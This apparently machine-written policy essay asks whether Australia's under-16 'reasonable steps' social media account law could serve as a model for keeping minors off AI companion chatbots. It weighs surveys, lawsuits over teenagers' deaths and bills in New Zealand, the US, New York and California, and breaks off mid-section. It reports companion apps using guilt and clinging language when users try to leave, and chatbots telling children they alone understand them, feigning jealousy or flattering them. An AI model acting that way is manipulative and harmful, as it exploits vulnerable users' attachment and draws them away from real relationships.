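# Australia's "reasonable steps" age law as a model for keeping minors off AI companion chatbots

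## What Australia's minimum-age law requires

On 10 December 2025 Australia began to enforce a minimum age of 16 for holding a social media account, the first country to do so, according to the law firm Kennedys in *Australia’s Social Media Ban for under 16s (APAC)*. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024), or the Minimum Age Act, created the requirement by adding Part 4A to the Online Safety Act 2021. The duty falls entirely on the companies that run the platforms. They must take reasonable steps to prevent Australian children under 16 from having accounts, and they choose most of those steps themselves. An independent regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, oversees the scheme. Both the Commissioner and her office are usually called "eSafety".

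Lawmakers have also begun to write rules for a newer product, companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed or marketed to sustain a social, emotional or romantic relationship with the user. Some want to keep minors off them entirely. Australia's law is an appealing model because it is short and already in force, but whether it suits this purpose depends on exactly what it requires, and of whom.

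### The duty and who carries it

Under section 63D, the core of the Act, a provider of an age-restricted social media platform "must take reasonable steps to prevent age-restricted users having accounts" with that platform. An age-restricted user is an Australian child under 16. If a provider fails in this duty, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to tens of millions of Australian dollars.

The duty applies to accounts, so a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube videos without logging in or look up a business's page on Facebook. Michelle Rowland, then the communications minister, gave two reasons for regulating "having an account" in the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 second reading speech* (2024). It placed less of a burden on the wider population than a rule on access would have, and the features that worried the government, such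 as persistent notifications and alerts, mostly reach users who are logged in. The duty also covers accounts that children opened before the law existed, so platforms had to search their existing users as well as screen new ones.

Only a provider can breach section 63D. Part 4A contains no penalty for a child who opens an account or for a parent who helps, and eSafety's *Social media age restrictions and your family* tells parents that an under-16 with an account is not breaking the law. A child who is cyberbullied on a platform that should not have given them an account may reasonably fear losing it if they report the bullying. eSafety's *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs* says the office will not tell the platform the child's age when it handles such a report, though the platform may work it out.

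A parent cannot waive the age limit, because the Act has no exception for a child whose parent agrees. The word "consent" appears only in section 63F, a privacy provision, where it concerns a person's agreement to further uses of the data collected by an age check. ReachOut, an Australian youth mental health service, tells families in its *Parents' and carers' guide to the social media age restrictions* that a parent's consent cannot override the company's obligation to detect and remove the child's account.

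Parents sometimes run an account for a child who plays sport or makes music, or let a child use an account in the parent's name. In these cases eSafety considers who actually holds the account, and a platform that is satisfied the holder is the child should remove it. A parent who has watched a sensible 15-year-old use Instagram without trouble may find this heavy-handed. The regulator argues that a rule for everyone spares parents from choosing between allowing something they distrust and leaving their child the only one without it. They can say "not yet" instead of yes or no. This argument depends on most children being off the platforms, since a child whose friends all still have accounts is left out much as before.

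### From bill to start date

Until 2024 Australia had no legal minimum age for social media. *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Fraser and Griffiths, 2024), explains that the familiar limit of 13 came from the platforms, which were following a United States rule on children's privacy, and that children got round it easily. On 8 November 2024 the National Cabinet, made up of the prime minister and the state and territory leaders, endorsed a limit of 16.

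Parliament then passed the bill in eight days. The government introduced it on 21 November, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2024), and a Senate committee had until 26 November to hold its inquiry and report. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 27 November. The Australian Government's *Social media minimum age and age assurance trial fact sheet* gives 29 November as the date it completed its passage through Parliament. Royal Assent, which makes a bill an Act, came on 10 December 2024.

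The duty did not bind anyone for another year. The bill as introduced, Fraser and Griffiths note, required the minister to wait at least twelve months, but the Act as passed allowed a wait of at most twelve. The relevant section commenced on 11 December 2024, so the deadline was 11 December 2025, and the duty took effect on 10 December 2025. In July 2025 the minister made rules that exclude several kinds of service, including messaging apps and online games. eSafety published its guidance on reasonable steps on 16 September 2025, which left platforms less than three months to act on it.

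eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* lists ten platforms that the regulator considers covered by the law: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The list has no legal force of its own. Parliament wrote a general definition based on social interaction between users, and each provider must judge whether its service fits. Some companies outside the ten have decided that theirs does. Bluesky raised its Australian minimum age from 13 to 16, while the company behind Tinder and Hinge kept its existing limit of 18.

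### Four ways of establishing age

The Act does not specify how a platform must find out who is under 16. It does not define "reasonable steps" or use the phrase "age assurance", the general name for any way of establishing how old a user is. Parliament gave eSafety the job of writing guidelines, which do not have the force of legislation. According to the Australian Government fact sheet *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the guidelines do not require or endorse a particular technology. The Act does place one limit on the choice, which is that a platform may not make a government identity document the only way to pass an age check.

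Age assurance covers four quite different things, and arguments about age limits often go wrong because people run them together.

Self-declaration means accepting the age a user gives, as a brewery website does when it asks for a year of birth and lets in anyone who types 1980. It is free, but it stops only underage users who answer truthfully. eSafety has told the ten platforms that they can no longer rely on a birth date alone.

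Age verification checks a reliable record, such as an identity document or a bank's data. For example, a shop assistant may ask to see a driving licence before selling wine. The result is as reliable as the record, provided the record belongs to the person presenting it. However, adults must share private information with a company they may not trust.

Age estimation judges age from a physical feature, usually the face. Online, software does this with a short video. Kennedys reports that most of the covered platforms ask for a video selfie, with a government identity document as the alternative. Estimation works well for a 50-year-old but much less well near the cutoff, because a child aged 15 years and 10 months doesn't look reliably different from one who has just turned 16.

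Age inference uses behaviour or account data, rather than identity documents, to judge a user's age. In the regulator's example, Facebook can safely assume that someone who has held an account since 2006 is over 16. Other signs suggest that a user is under 16, such as activity that follows the school timetable or contacts who all seem to be under 16.

These categories overlap slightly. The government's fact sheet puts a person's language under estimation, alongside face and voice, while eSafety lists language level and style among the signals a platform can draw from an account. What somebody types is better classed as inference, since it is behaviour that the person can easily change. This distinction matters much more for a chatbot than for a video platform, because a chatbot may know little about a user beyond the conversation.

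Age inference also affects whether every adult has to prove their age. Fraser and Griffiths record that on 5 November 2024, about two weeks before the bill appeared, a government official told a Senate hearing that all account holders would have to do so. In September 2025, eSafety said instead that a platform need not check a user if it already has accurate data showing that the user is 16 or older. Section 63D is compatible with either position because it does not mention checks.

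The government encourages platforms to layer the methods. A platform might infer the age of long-standing users, use a selfie to estimate the age of users it is unsure about, and offer verification to an adult whom the software has mistaken for a child.

### When a platform breaks the law

A duty of this type is outcome-based, meaning the legislature states the result it wants and leaves the means to whoever carries the duty. Under workplace safety law in Australia, as in Britain, an employer must protect workers so far as is reasonably practicable. The general duty does not spell out the precautions, and a warehouse and a hospital meet it in very different ways. The alternative is to prescribe the technique a provider must use or the accuracy it must achieve, much as a building code may fix the height of a stair rail. The height of a stair rail is easy to check, while judging whether steps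 are reasonable takes evidence and argument. In return, Parliament need not rewrite the rule whenever the technology changes.

The phrase "reasonable steps" was already common in Australian law on digital platforms. *Reasonable Steps*, by the policy group Reset Tech Australia, lists several earlier uses. One is in the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, under which services must take reasonable steps to keep their users safe.

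Under section 63D, a platform's liability depends on whether its precautions were good enough, so the term "outcome-based" can mislead. An underage account is like an accident at a work site, which can happen even when the employer has been careful but raises the question of whether the precautions were adequate. Had Parliament written that no under-16 may hold an account, every such account would have been a breach, however hard the company had tried.

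A platform that estimates age from faces, watches for signs that an account belongs to a child and acts on reports from parents may well have complied with the law, even if a 15-year-old gets past these checks using his older brother's face. A platform that only asks new users for a birth date has probably broken the law, even if very few children signed up. eSafety also considers a provider's scale and expertise, so a small forum might satisfy the duty with measures that would seem too weak for TikTok.

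Officials have described the test in similar terms from the start. Rowland told Parliament that a "systemic failure" to limit circumvention could amount to a breach, and eSafety's public guidance uses the phrase "unreasonable failure". eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on the first three months, gives the fullest account. The regulator considers all of a platform's steps together and gives most weight to its systems and processes. It also looks at account numbers but does not treat them as decisive. When it found that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had accounts, it opened investigations rather than declare the law broken.

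According to the same report, some platforms had let under-16s repeat the same age check until it returned a result of 16 or over. An investigator may learn very little from one child fooling a face scan, but allowing unlimited attempts is a company decision, and the investigator can ask why the company made it. In a contested case, a court rather than eSafety decides what was reasonable, based on evidence about that service and the technology available to it. A provider therefore cannot be certain in advance that it has done enough. Companies tend to dislike this uncertainty, as do regulators once they have to prove a case.

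### The question for companion chatbots

None of the ten platforms is primarily a chatbot. The definition of a covered service requires interaction between two or more users, so an app in which a person talks only to a machine falls outside it. Australia has since brought AI chatbots under a separate law. According to *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, on 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires technology companies to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs and sets minimum safety standards for online services, including chatbots. That duty governs how a service treats its users, whereas section 63D governs who may have an account.

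A legislature that wants an age limit for chatbots could start from section 63D of the Australian law, since its operative words don't mention feeds, followers or posts. Could it replace "social media platform" with "companion chatbot" and keep the rest?

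## Whether the case for a minimum age holds for companion chatbots

Australia's rule could easily be reworded to cover companion chatbots, but it is less clear whether the reasons for it apply to a product that works differently. The case for a social media minimum age rests on five claims: the service harms young users; the harm comes from its design; parents cannot deal with it alone, because a child who leaves loses touch with friends who stay; waiting a few years does little damage; and the provider is best placed to act.

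For companion chatbots, the claims about design and the provider hold at least as well as they do for social media. The claim about friends fails, but parents face another obstacle because many of them do not know their child is using a companion. The evidence of harm is serious but limited. Whether children lose much by waiting depends on whether the law covers only dedicated companions or also general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

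### How many minors use companions, and with what effect

Estimates of the share of minors who have used a companion range from about one in twelve in Australia to nearly three in four in the United States. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for young people, surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Just over half of the teenagers were regular users, according to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). In Australia, Herbert, Lister and colleagues surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety in February and March 2026, and 8% had ever used a companion (*Talking to machines*, 2026).

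Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a companion. Common Sense Media asked about "digital friends or characters" that a teenager could text or talk to at any time. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained that this included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. Robb, who co-authored the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may also have confused companions with the language models behind them. Herbert and colleagues counted only apps that companies market as sources of friendship, emotional support or romance.

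The survey counted general-purpose assistants separately. It found that 78% of the children had used one, and half of those, or about four in ten of all the children surveyed, had used it for something personal, such as health advice, talking about their feelings or role play. The share of minors a chatbot law should cover is therefore 8% if the concern is companion apps, or about 40% if it is personal use of chatbots.

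The same survey is the best source on what children encounter in these conversations. One in five users reported at least one interaction that the researchers classed as potentially inappropriate or harmful, including 6% who reported harmful advice and 9% who reported hateful remarks about a group of people. But the question covered assistants and companions together, and nearly all the children who answered it had used an assistant, so the figure reflects experiences with ChatGPT much more than with Character.AI, the most popular companion app. The same is true of the 85% who had felt something positive and the 47% who had felt something negative while using these tools. The most common negative feeling was confusion, which would include being confused by an algebra explanation.

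The researchers drew the children from online panels and relied on the children's own reports, which may understate the use of apps that children prefer to keep quiet about. They also finished before 9 March 2026, when Australian codes began to require AI services to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material from children.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a link between AI use and loneliness in a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The nonprofit does not claim that AI made them lonely. Lonely children may go looking for someone to talk to. The survey also counted the summaries at the top of a Google search as AI, so its figures are not specific to companion chatbots.

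Two studies of companion chatbots specifically come closer to showing cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then 439 of them again an average of a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, which the paper explains by reduced contact with other people. That mechanism is plausible, but more than six in ten participants had dropped out by the second survey, and two surveys make it hard to tell whether the app crowded out friendships or people with failing friendships kept using it.

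In the other study, an experiment summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion every day for 21 days or to play word games instead. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Three weeks is a short time to form a bond, and people assigned to a companion may respond differently from people who sought one out. Neither study looked at teenagers separately, so the findings may not apply to a 14-year-old.

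### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Deaths are too rare for a survey of two thousand children to detect. The most serious evidence comes from court filings, and courts have tested very little of it.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, alleging that the app caused the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued its two co-founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary drawn from court dockets, reports that Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go forward in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it, and pointed to the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution's First Amendment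 protects from government restriction.

Neither ruling led to a trial. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and on 15 October the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month. Moen reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

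The unresolved cases are mostly against OpenAI and concern ChatGPT, which was not designed as a companion. In the first prominent one, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a 16-year-old who had died sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). California's courts have since coordinated the case with similar suits over OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. In June 2026 The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quoted the plaintiffs' own account of eight of the cases. Five of the eight involved deaths, including those of two minors, aged 16 and 17.

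These cases are at an early stage. In August the judge approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another suit against OpenAI, over the death of a 15-year-old.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, following one from Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. No court had ruled on the state suits by 25 October.

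A settlement does not establish what caused a death, and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because of a crisis that began elsewhere. But if the provider has kept the conversation, a court can read exactly what the chatbot wrote to the child before the death, whereas most complaints about social media would require it to reconstruct months of scrolling.

On the whole, the evidence supports the claim that companions and other chatbots can seriously harm some young people, but it does not show that they harm the average young user. Even critics of age limits accept the first point. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) says that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective rules, but calls the effects of chatbots and companions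 under-researched.

Supporters of an age limit answer that waiting for better research is itself a choice. The independent MP Kate Chaney wants Australia to extend its under-16 rule to AI chatbots to "get ahead of the curve" rather than deal with the damage in 15 years (Chaney, *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban*, 2026). The government has refused, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, says existing laws already protect young people. Chaney's argument has some force, since the subjects of a long-term study begun today would be adults by the time the results came out. But a precautionary case also has to weigh the drawbacks of an age limit, which differ greatly from one kind of chatbot to another.

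### Whether the design is at fault

Critics of social media blame features that companies chose, such as endless feeds and persistent notifications. Companion apps have fewer feeds, but their central feature is the user's attachment to the chatbot. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) says that, unlike general-purpose chatbots, these apps let users talk to characters with distinct personalities, such as a friend, a romantic partner or an anime figure. It adds that the characters tend to be highly affirming. Companies earn more, or hope to, when users come back.

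The clearest evidence that some companies exploit users' attachment is how their apps respond to goodbyes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user tried to leave. The tactics included appeals to guilt, hints that the user was about to miss something, and language suggesting that the character was physically holding the user back. In a sample of the general population, these tactics significantly increased engagement.

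Australian children report similar experiences. Among users of any AI tool, 8% told Herbert and colleagues that it had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% that it had suggested it was the only one that understood them, and 3% that it had claimed to be jealous of time they spent with friends or family. These children, again, mostly used general-purpose assistants, which suggests that the behaviour is not confined to apps sold as companions.

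Ambrose disputes much of this, arguing that "addiction" is not a scientifically or medically accurate word for chatbot use and that the research does not show health harms on the scale of those from alcohol or cigarettes. Ambrose also considers "sycophancy", the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, too vague for a statute, since people disagree about what is polite and what is flattery. The report cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice.

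The point about vagueness is a good one, and the result about word games is another reason to be careful with the word "addiction". But a harm can justify a rule even if it is smaller than that of cigarettes. I think the *Science* finding helps the other side, because customer choice will not correct a product that users like more even as it advises them badly. Ambrose accepts part of the complaint, objecting to a companion that becomes "sad" when a user doesn't log in every day.

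The claim about design therefore holds for companion chatbots, and may be even stronger than for social media, where much of the harm comes from what other users post. But it also makes an age limit harder to justify. If the problem is a character's manipulative goodbyes, the provider can remove them and a 15-year-old can keep using the chatbot.

The best argument for a minimum age is that some of the harm comes from the relationship itself and would remain however the product was redesigned. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) separates three layers of harm: missing guardrails, designs that create dependence, and disruption of children's social development. A patient, flattering character that never needs anything in return could cause the third without any manipulative design. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes a possible vicious cycle in which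 people who lack relationships turn to chatbots, pick up poor social habits from them, and then find human relationships even harder. *Living with AI Companions* offers some support for a version of this. ARI nonetheless would not exclude minors, and proposes a default setting in which the chatbot does not present itself as a person. The choice between excluding minors and redesigning the product depends on how much of the harm comes from manipulative design and how much from the relationship itself.

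### Why leaving a chatbot is different

Australia's case for a minimum age relied heavily on the argument about friends. The regulator defends a rule for everyone on the ground that no parent wants their child to be the only one left out. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Each family that gives in makes it harder for the others to hold out, so parents acting separately cannot keep their children off the platform, even if they all want to.

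A parent can refuse a child a companion chatbot without cutting her off from anyone. If a 14-year-old girl stops talking to a character on Character.AI, she leaves no friends behind there, and the character's usefulness to her doesn't depend on her classmates using it. There may be some social pressure, since teenagers compare apps. Herbert and colleagues' figures don't show how much, because their published list of reasons for using AI doesn't include friends' use. But only 4% of children had used a companion in the previous four weeks, so a child without one is in a large majority.

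Parents have a different problem, because they often do not know that their child is using a companion. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through a parent and compared the children's answers with the parents'. Among parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of those whose child had used a companion. Most parents had tried an assistant themselves but only 5% had tried a companion, so even a parent who finds a companion app on their child's phone may have little idea what it does.

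Children do not always tell an adult when a chatbot says something inappropriate. In the American census, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or said something that wasn't acceptable or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened. A child's friends may see an awkward exchange on Instagram and mention it to somebody, but nobody else sees a conversation with a companion chatbot.

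Parents' ignorance of companion apps is a reason to put a duty on the provider, since parents cannot supervise an app they have never heard of. It is a weaker reason for overriding parents who do know about the app. Australia's law makes no exception for parental consent because of a collective-action problem. If half the parents in a class consented, the other half would again face pressure to do the same. But a parent who has looked at a companion app and lets a 15-year-old use it puts little pressure on other families. A legislature that copies Australia's refusal of parental consent therefore needs another justification, such as the view that the product is too risky for any parent to approve, as many countries have decided about tobacco.

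The alternative of telling parents more has its own drawbacks. Ambrose points out that young people talk to chatbots about subjects they feel unsafe raising at home, including sexuality and mental health, and that giving parents the conversation logs could endanger a child whose parents do not have the child's interests at heart. Ambrose still relies heavily on parental controls, but controls within an app protect only the children whose parents know about the app.

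### What a child loses by waiting

A child kept off Instagram until 16 can still message friends and watch videos, and can open an account later. A teenager who role-plays with an anime character out of boredom would probably lose even less by being kept off companion chatbots. Ambrose, arguing for digital literacy lessons, notes that children generally do not fully develop the ability to understand long-term consequences until about 15 or 16. This also supports making them wait, though it supports an age limit of 16 better than one of 18.

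Other teenagers may lose something they value. Ambrose's strongest objection to a ban is that companions are available at three in the morning, when a lonely teenager may have nobody else to talk to, and that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. According to Brookings' *How should we approach chatbots mental health and privacy concerns*, about 13% of American adolescents and young adults have used generative AI for mental health advice. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also cites research on students who used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early language model. Of these students, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in comparable student populations. The paper takes this as a sign that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. However, lonely students may seek out a chatbot without being helped by it.

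The Australian figures make the dilemma harder to resolve because the children with most to lose from an age limit also appear to face the greatest risks. Companion use was 17% among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, compared with 7% among children without a disability. It was 27% among sexually diverse teenagers and 8% among straight ones, although the first group contained only 96 people. Children with a disability were more likely than others to say that an AI tool had made them feel liked, valued or accepted (51% against 44%), but also more likely to say that one had made them feel something negative (54% against 45%). Sexually diverse teenagers had potentially harmful interactions about twice as often as their straight peers. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, also conclude that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally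 vulnerable adolescents. An age limit would protect these young people but also take away a possible source of acceptance, and no study has yet established which effect is larger.

The loss is much smaller if the law covers only dedicated companions. Among children who had used an assistant, 46% had sought personal advice from it. Among companion users, only 28% had sought advice from a companion, while 43% had used one socially, to chat about their interests, role-play or flirt. The companion group contained just 77 children, so its percentages are rough, but the pattern is plausible because most children who want to ask a chatbot about a rash or a panic attack ask ChatGPT, which a companion-only law would not cover.

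A narrow rule also protects fewer children, and it would not have covered the product in *Raine*. A rule that did cover it would take away homework help from many children in the age group, since 46% of the children in eSafety's survey who had used these tools wanted help with schoolwork or study. The claim that making children wait is harmless is therefore reasonable for a dedicated companion but very hard to defend for a general-purpose chatbot.

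An age limit modeled on Australia's would do more than delay children's use of companion chatbots. Because Australia's duty covers existing accounts, such a limit would also end relationships that some children already have. A teenager who has confided in the same character every night for a year may take its disappearance badly, so lawmakers ought to consider how to end these relationships.

### Why the duty falls on the provider

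A cruel comment on social media comes from another person, and the platform's part is to spread it or fail to remove it, whereas a companion app's own system generates every reply. Users often invent the characters, but the company decides what the system will and will not write, and what a 13-year-old can get a chatbot to write depends heavily on those decisions. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, by researchers at New York University, notes that some companies, including OpenAI, have prohibited sexual content for all users while others have taken a different approach.

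Several companion providers did little on their own to keep children out. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes the legal notices that eSafety sent in October 2025 to four of them, Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi, asking what they had done to protect children between July and September. In announcing the results, eSafety said that none of the four had any meaningful age checks. They relied mainly on users to state their own age. Chub AI and Nomi had not looked for vulnerabilities in all the models behind their services, according to a briefing in eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026).

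When Herbert and colleagues checked in March 2026, the terms of use of six companions, including Chai, Chub AI, Nomi and Replika, already restricted them to adults. Of the children surveyed, 2% had used a companion of this kind. A statutory duty would mainly require the companies behind these apps to enforce their existing rule.

The claim about the provider is the strongest of the five, but it is weaker in practice because some of these companies are financially fragile. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company kept operating while it looked for a buyer, and the court approved a sale process on 4 November, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction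 Notice* (2026). Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) reports that the proposed buyer of the app and its data, including private conversations, is a newly incorporated company offering $32 million. A duty needs to apply to whoever runs the service next, because a large fine has little effect on a firm that has no money left to pay it.

Like the claim about design, this one gives no reason to prefer a minimum age over changes to the chatbot, because a company that can keep children out can also make those changes.

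### The charge of copying social media law

Ambrose argues that legislators are applying ineffective social media measures to chatbots, citing age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. As of August 2026, US states had introduced nearly 100 bills specific to chatbots. Ambrose objects to barring minors on the grounds that providers must check adults too, children get round bans, and bans raise First Amendment problems and cut young people off from support.

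Australian platforms do not have to check every adult's age, because they can rely on accurate data they already hold, but it is uncertain whether a chatbot company would have such data. The constitutional objection applies in the United States and has no direct bearing on Australia. Even in the United States, Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. The early Australian record gives some support to Ambrose's argument about children getting round the rules, but a limit that some children evade may still reduce use, by an amount that would need to be measured.

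Evidence about social media does not settle the case for a minimum age on companion chatbots. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Ban AI chatbots for children* treats the harm that social media does to the young as already clear and argues from there to chatbots. Even if that harm were beyond dispute, envy of a classmate's holiday photographs tells us little about attachment to a chatbot character. The courts have also not resolved the claim that social media's design is addictive. Meta recently settled one such case shortly before trial, as CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026) reports.

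Advocates of child safety have a better reply, based on how chatbots work. Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, argues that emotionally engaging designs risk manipulating young minds. Weiner wants products to be safe from the start, but argues that companies will not change their business models without immediate measures such as strong data privacy rules and large civil penalties for injuring children. On this view, the differences between chatbots and social media strengthen the case for regulation, because a company that generates the replies itself has less excuse than one that hosts other people's posts. This argument justifies a demanding duty on providers, but it does not by itself justify a minimum age, and most of Weiner's remedies are not age limits.

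Ambrose does not oppose every form of age limit. The report's preferred tool is a "child flag", a setting that a parent switches on once for a whole device and that apps serving age-restricted content must check. This would partly solve the problem of parents who don't know what their children use, since the flag would work even on an app the parent had never heard of. But it blocks only content already classed as age-restricted, so a legislature that adopted it would still have to decide whether to restrict companion chatbots, and up to what age.

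## Barring minors or changing how the chatbot treats them

A legislature that wants to protect minors from companion chatbots can impose an exclusion duty, a design duty, or both. An exclusion duty requires providers to keep people under a set age from opening accounts, as Australia's social media law does. A design duty lets minors use the service but requires providers to change how it behaves towards them. For example, the character should not tell a 14-year-old that it loves her or plead with her to stay, and the app should direct her to a crisis line if she talks about suicide.

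Legislatures have so far found design duties easier to pass than exclusion duties. In the table below, both exclusion duties are still bills, while every other measure has passed or is in force.

| Measure | What providers must do | Age group | Start | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand: Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill | Take reasonable steps to keep minors from holding accounts on companion services | Under 16 | None until enacted | Introduced August 2026; stalled before its first reading |
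| United States: GUARD Act | Bar minors from AI companions | Under 18 | 180 days after enactment | Bill |
| New York: S9051B | Block listed features | Under 18 | 1 January 2027 | Signed 28 October 2026 |
| California: SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Assess risks, set protective defaults and undergo audits, or exclude minors | Under 18 | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July 2027 | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| Australia: Age-Restricted Material Codes | Check age before supplying certain content | Under 18 | 9 March 2026 | In force |
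| Australia: Digital Duty of Care law | Keep the service safe, with added protection for children | Under 18 | 12 months after Royal Assent | Passed 25 November 2026 |

### New Zealand's bill and the GUARD Act

New Zealand's government has proposed extending the Australian rule to companion chatbots with little change to its wording. *What the Online Safety Bill means for digital platforms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, explains that operators would have to take reasonable steps to prevent New Zealanders under 16 from opening or keeping an account. The rule would cover social media platforms and AI companion services, meaning those whose main purpose is to simulate a social, emotional or personal relationship. It would exclude general-purpose chatbots, and the *Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill Summary*, a fact sheet from the National Party,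 which led the government, gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples. The maximum penalty would be NZ$40 million or 10% of the operator's global turnover, whichever is greater.

Unlike Australia's section 63D, the bill would also require every operator to assess in writing, at least once a year, the risks its service poses to users under 18, including those without accounts. The assessment would have to cover harmful content, advertising and risks from the service's design and business model. A senior manager would have to confirm that it is accurate, and would commit a crime by knowingly confirming a false one.

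The bill would require an operator to have a new assessment before any significant change to the platform, but it does not define "significant". This matters more for a chatbot than for a video platform, because replacing the language model behind a company's characters may change how all of them talk to children overnight. The duty is only to assess and report, so an operator that honestly described a manipulative character would have met it, though the description would be useful to the regulator and to anyone who later sued.

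National's coalition partners, ACT and New Zealand First, did not support the bill. News Wire's *Labour pledges under-16 social media ban to select committee in 100 days* (2026) reports that the government conceded that the bill could not reach a first reading before Parliament rose for the 7 November election. Labour promised to send the bill to a select committee within 100 days if it led the next government. interest.co.nz's *Labour backs under-16 social media ban* (2026) reports that Labour also wants a duty of care law like Australia's, so New Zealand could end up with both kinds of duty.

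Eleven days after the election, the World Socialist Web Site's *Bipartisan push to ban teens from social media in New Zealand* (2026), which opposes the ban, described both Labour and National as seeking it. In New Zealand, a bill lapses when a Parliament ends unless the new House votes to reinstate it, so support from the two largest parties does not by itself prevent this one from lapsing.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to set a nationwide US age limit of 18 for AI companions. As introduced, the bill would require companies to verify users' ages and keep minors off AI companions, with fines of up to $100,000 per violation. Its age limit is two years higher than Australia's, and it would require verification, while section 63D leaves the method open.

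Congress has not settled on an approach to children's safety online. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design features and AI chatbots, setting up a clash with a House-passed package that several senators called "toothless". Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

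### New York and California

New York's law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans particular chatbot behaviours. Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that, from 1 January, a chatbot may not pretend to have human emotions with a user under 18, claim a personal, romantic or professional relationship with a child, or ask unprompted emotional questions. The law also bans chatbots that promote suicide or self-harm or supply sexually explicit content. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as the destruction of unlawfully collected data and any AI models trained on it. A company whose main asset is its model may worry more about losing it than about the fine.

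Bot Mutiny's *Australia's House Passes Duty of Care Bill* (2026), a blog post that also summarises the New York law, counts twelve categories of banned features. According to the post, the ban covers both known minors and users whose age the operator has not checked. An adult who refuses to prove her age can therefore still use the chatbot, but only the version made for children.

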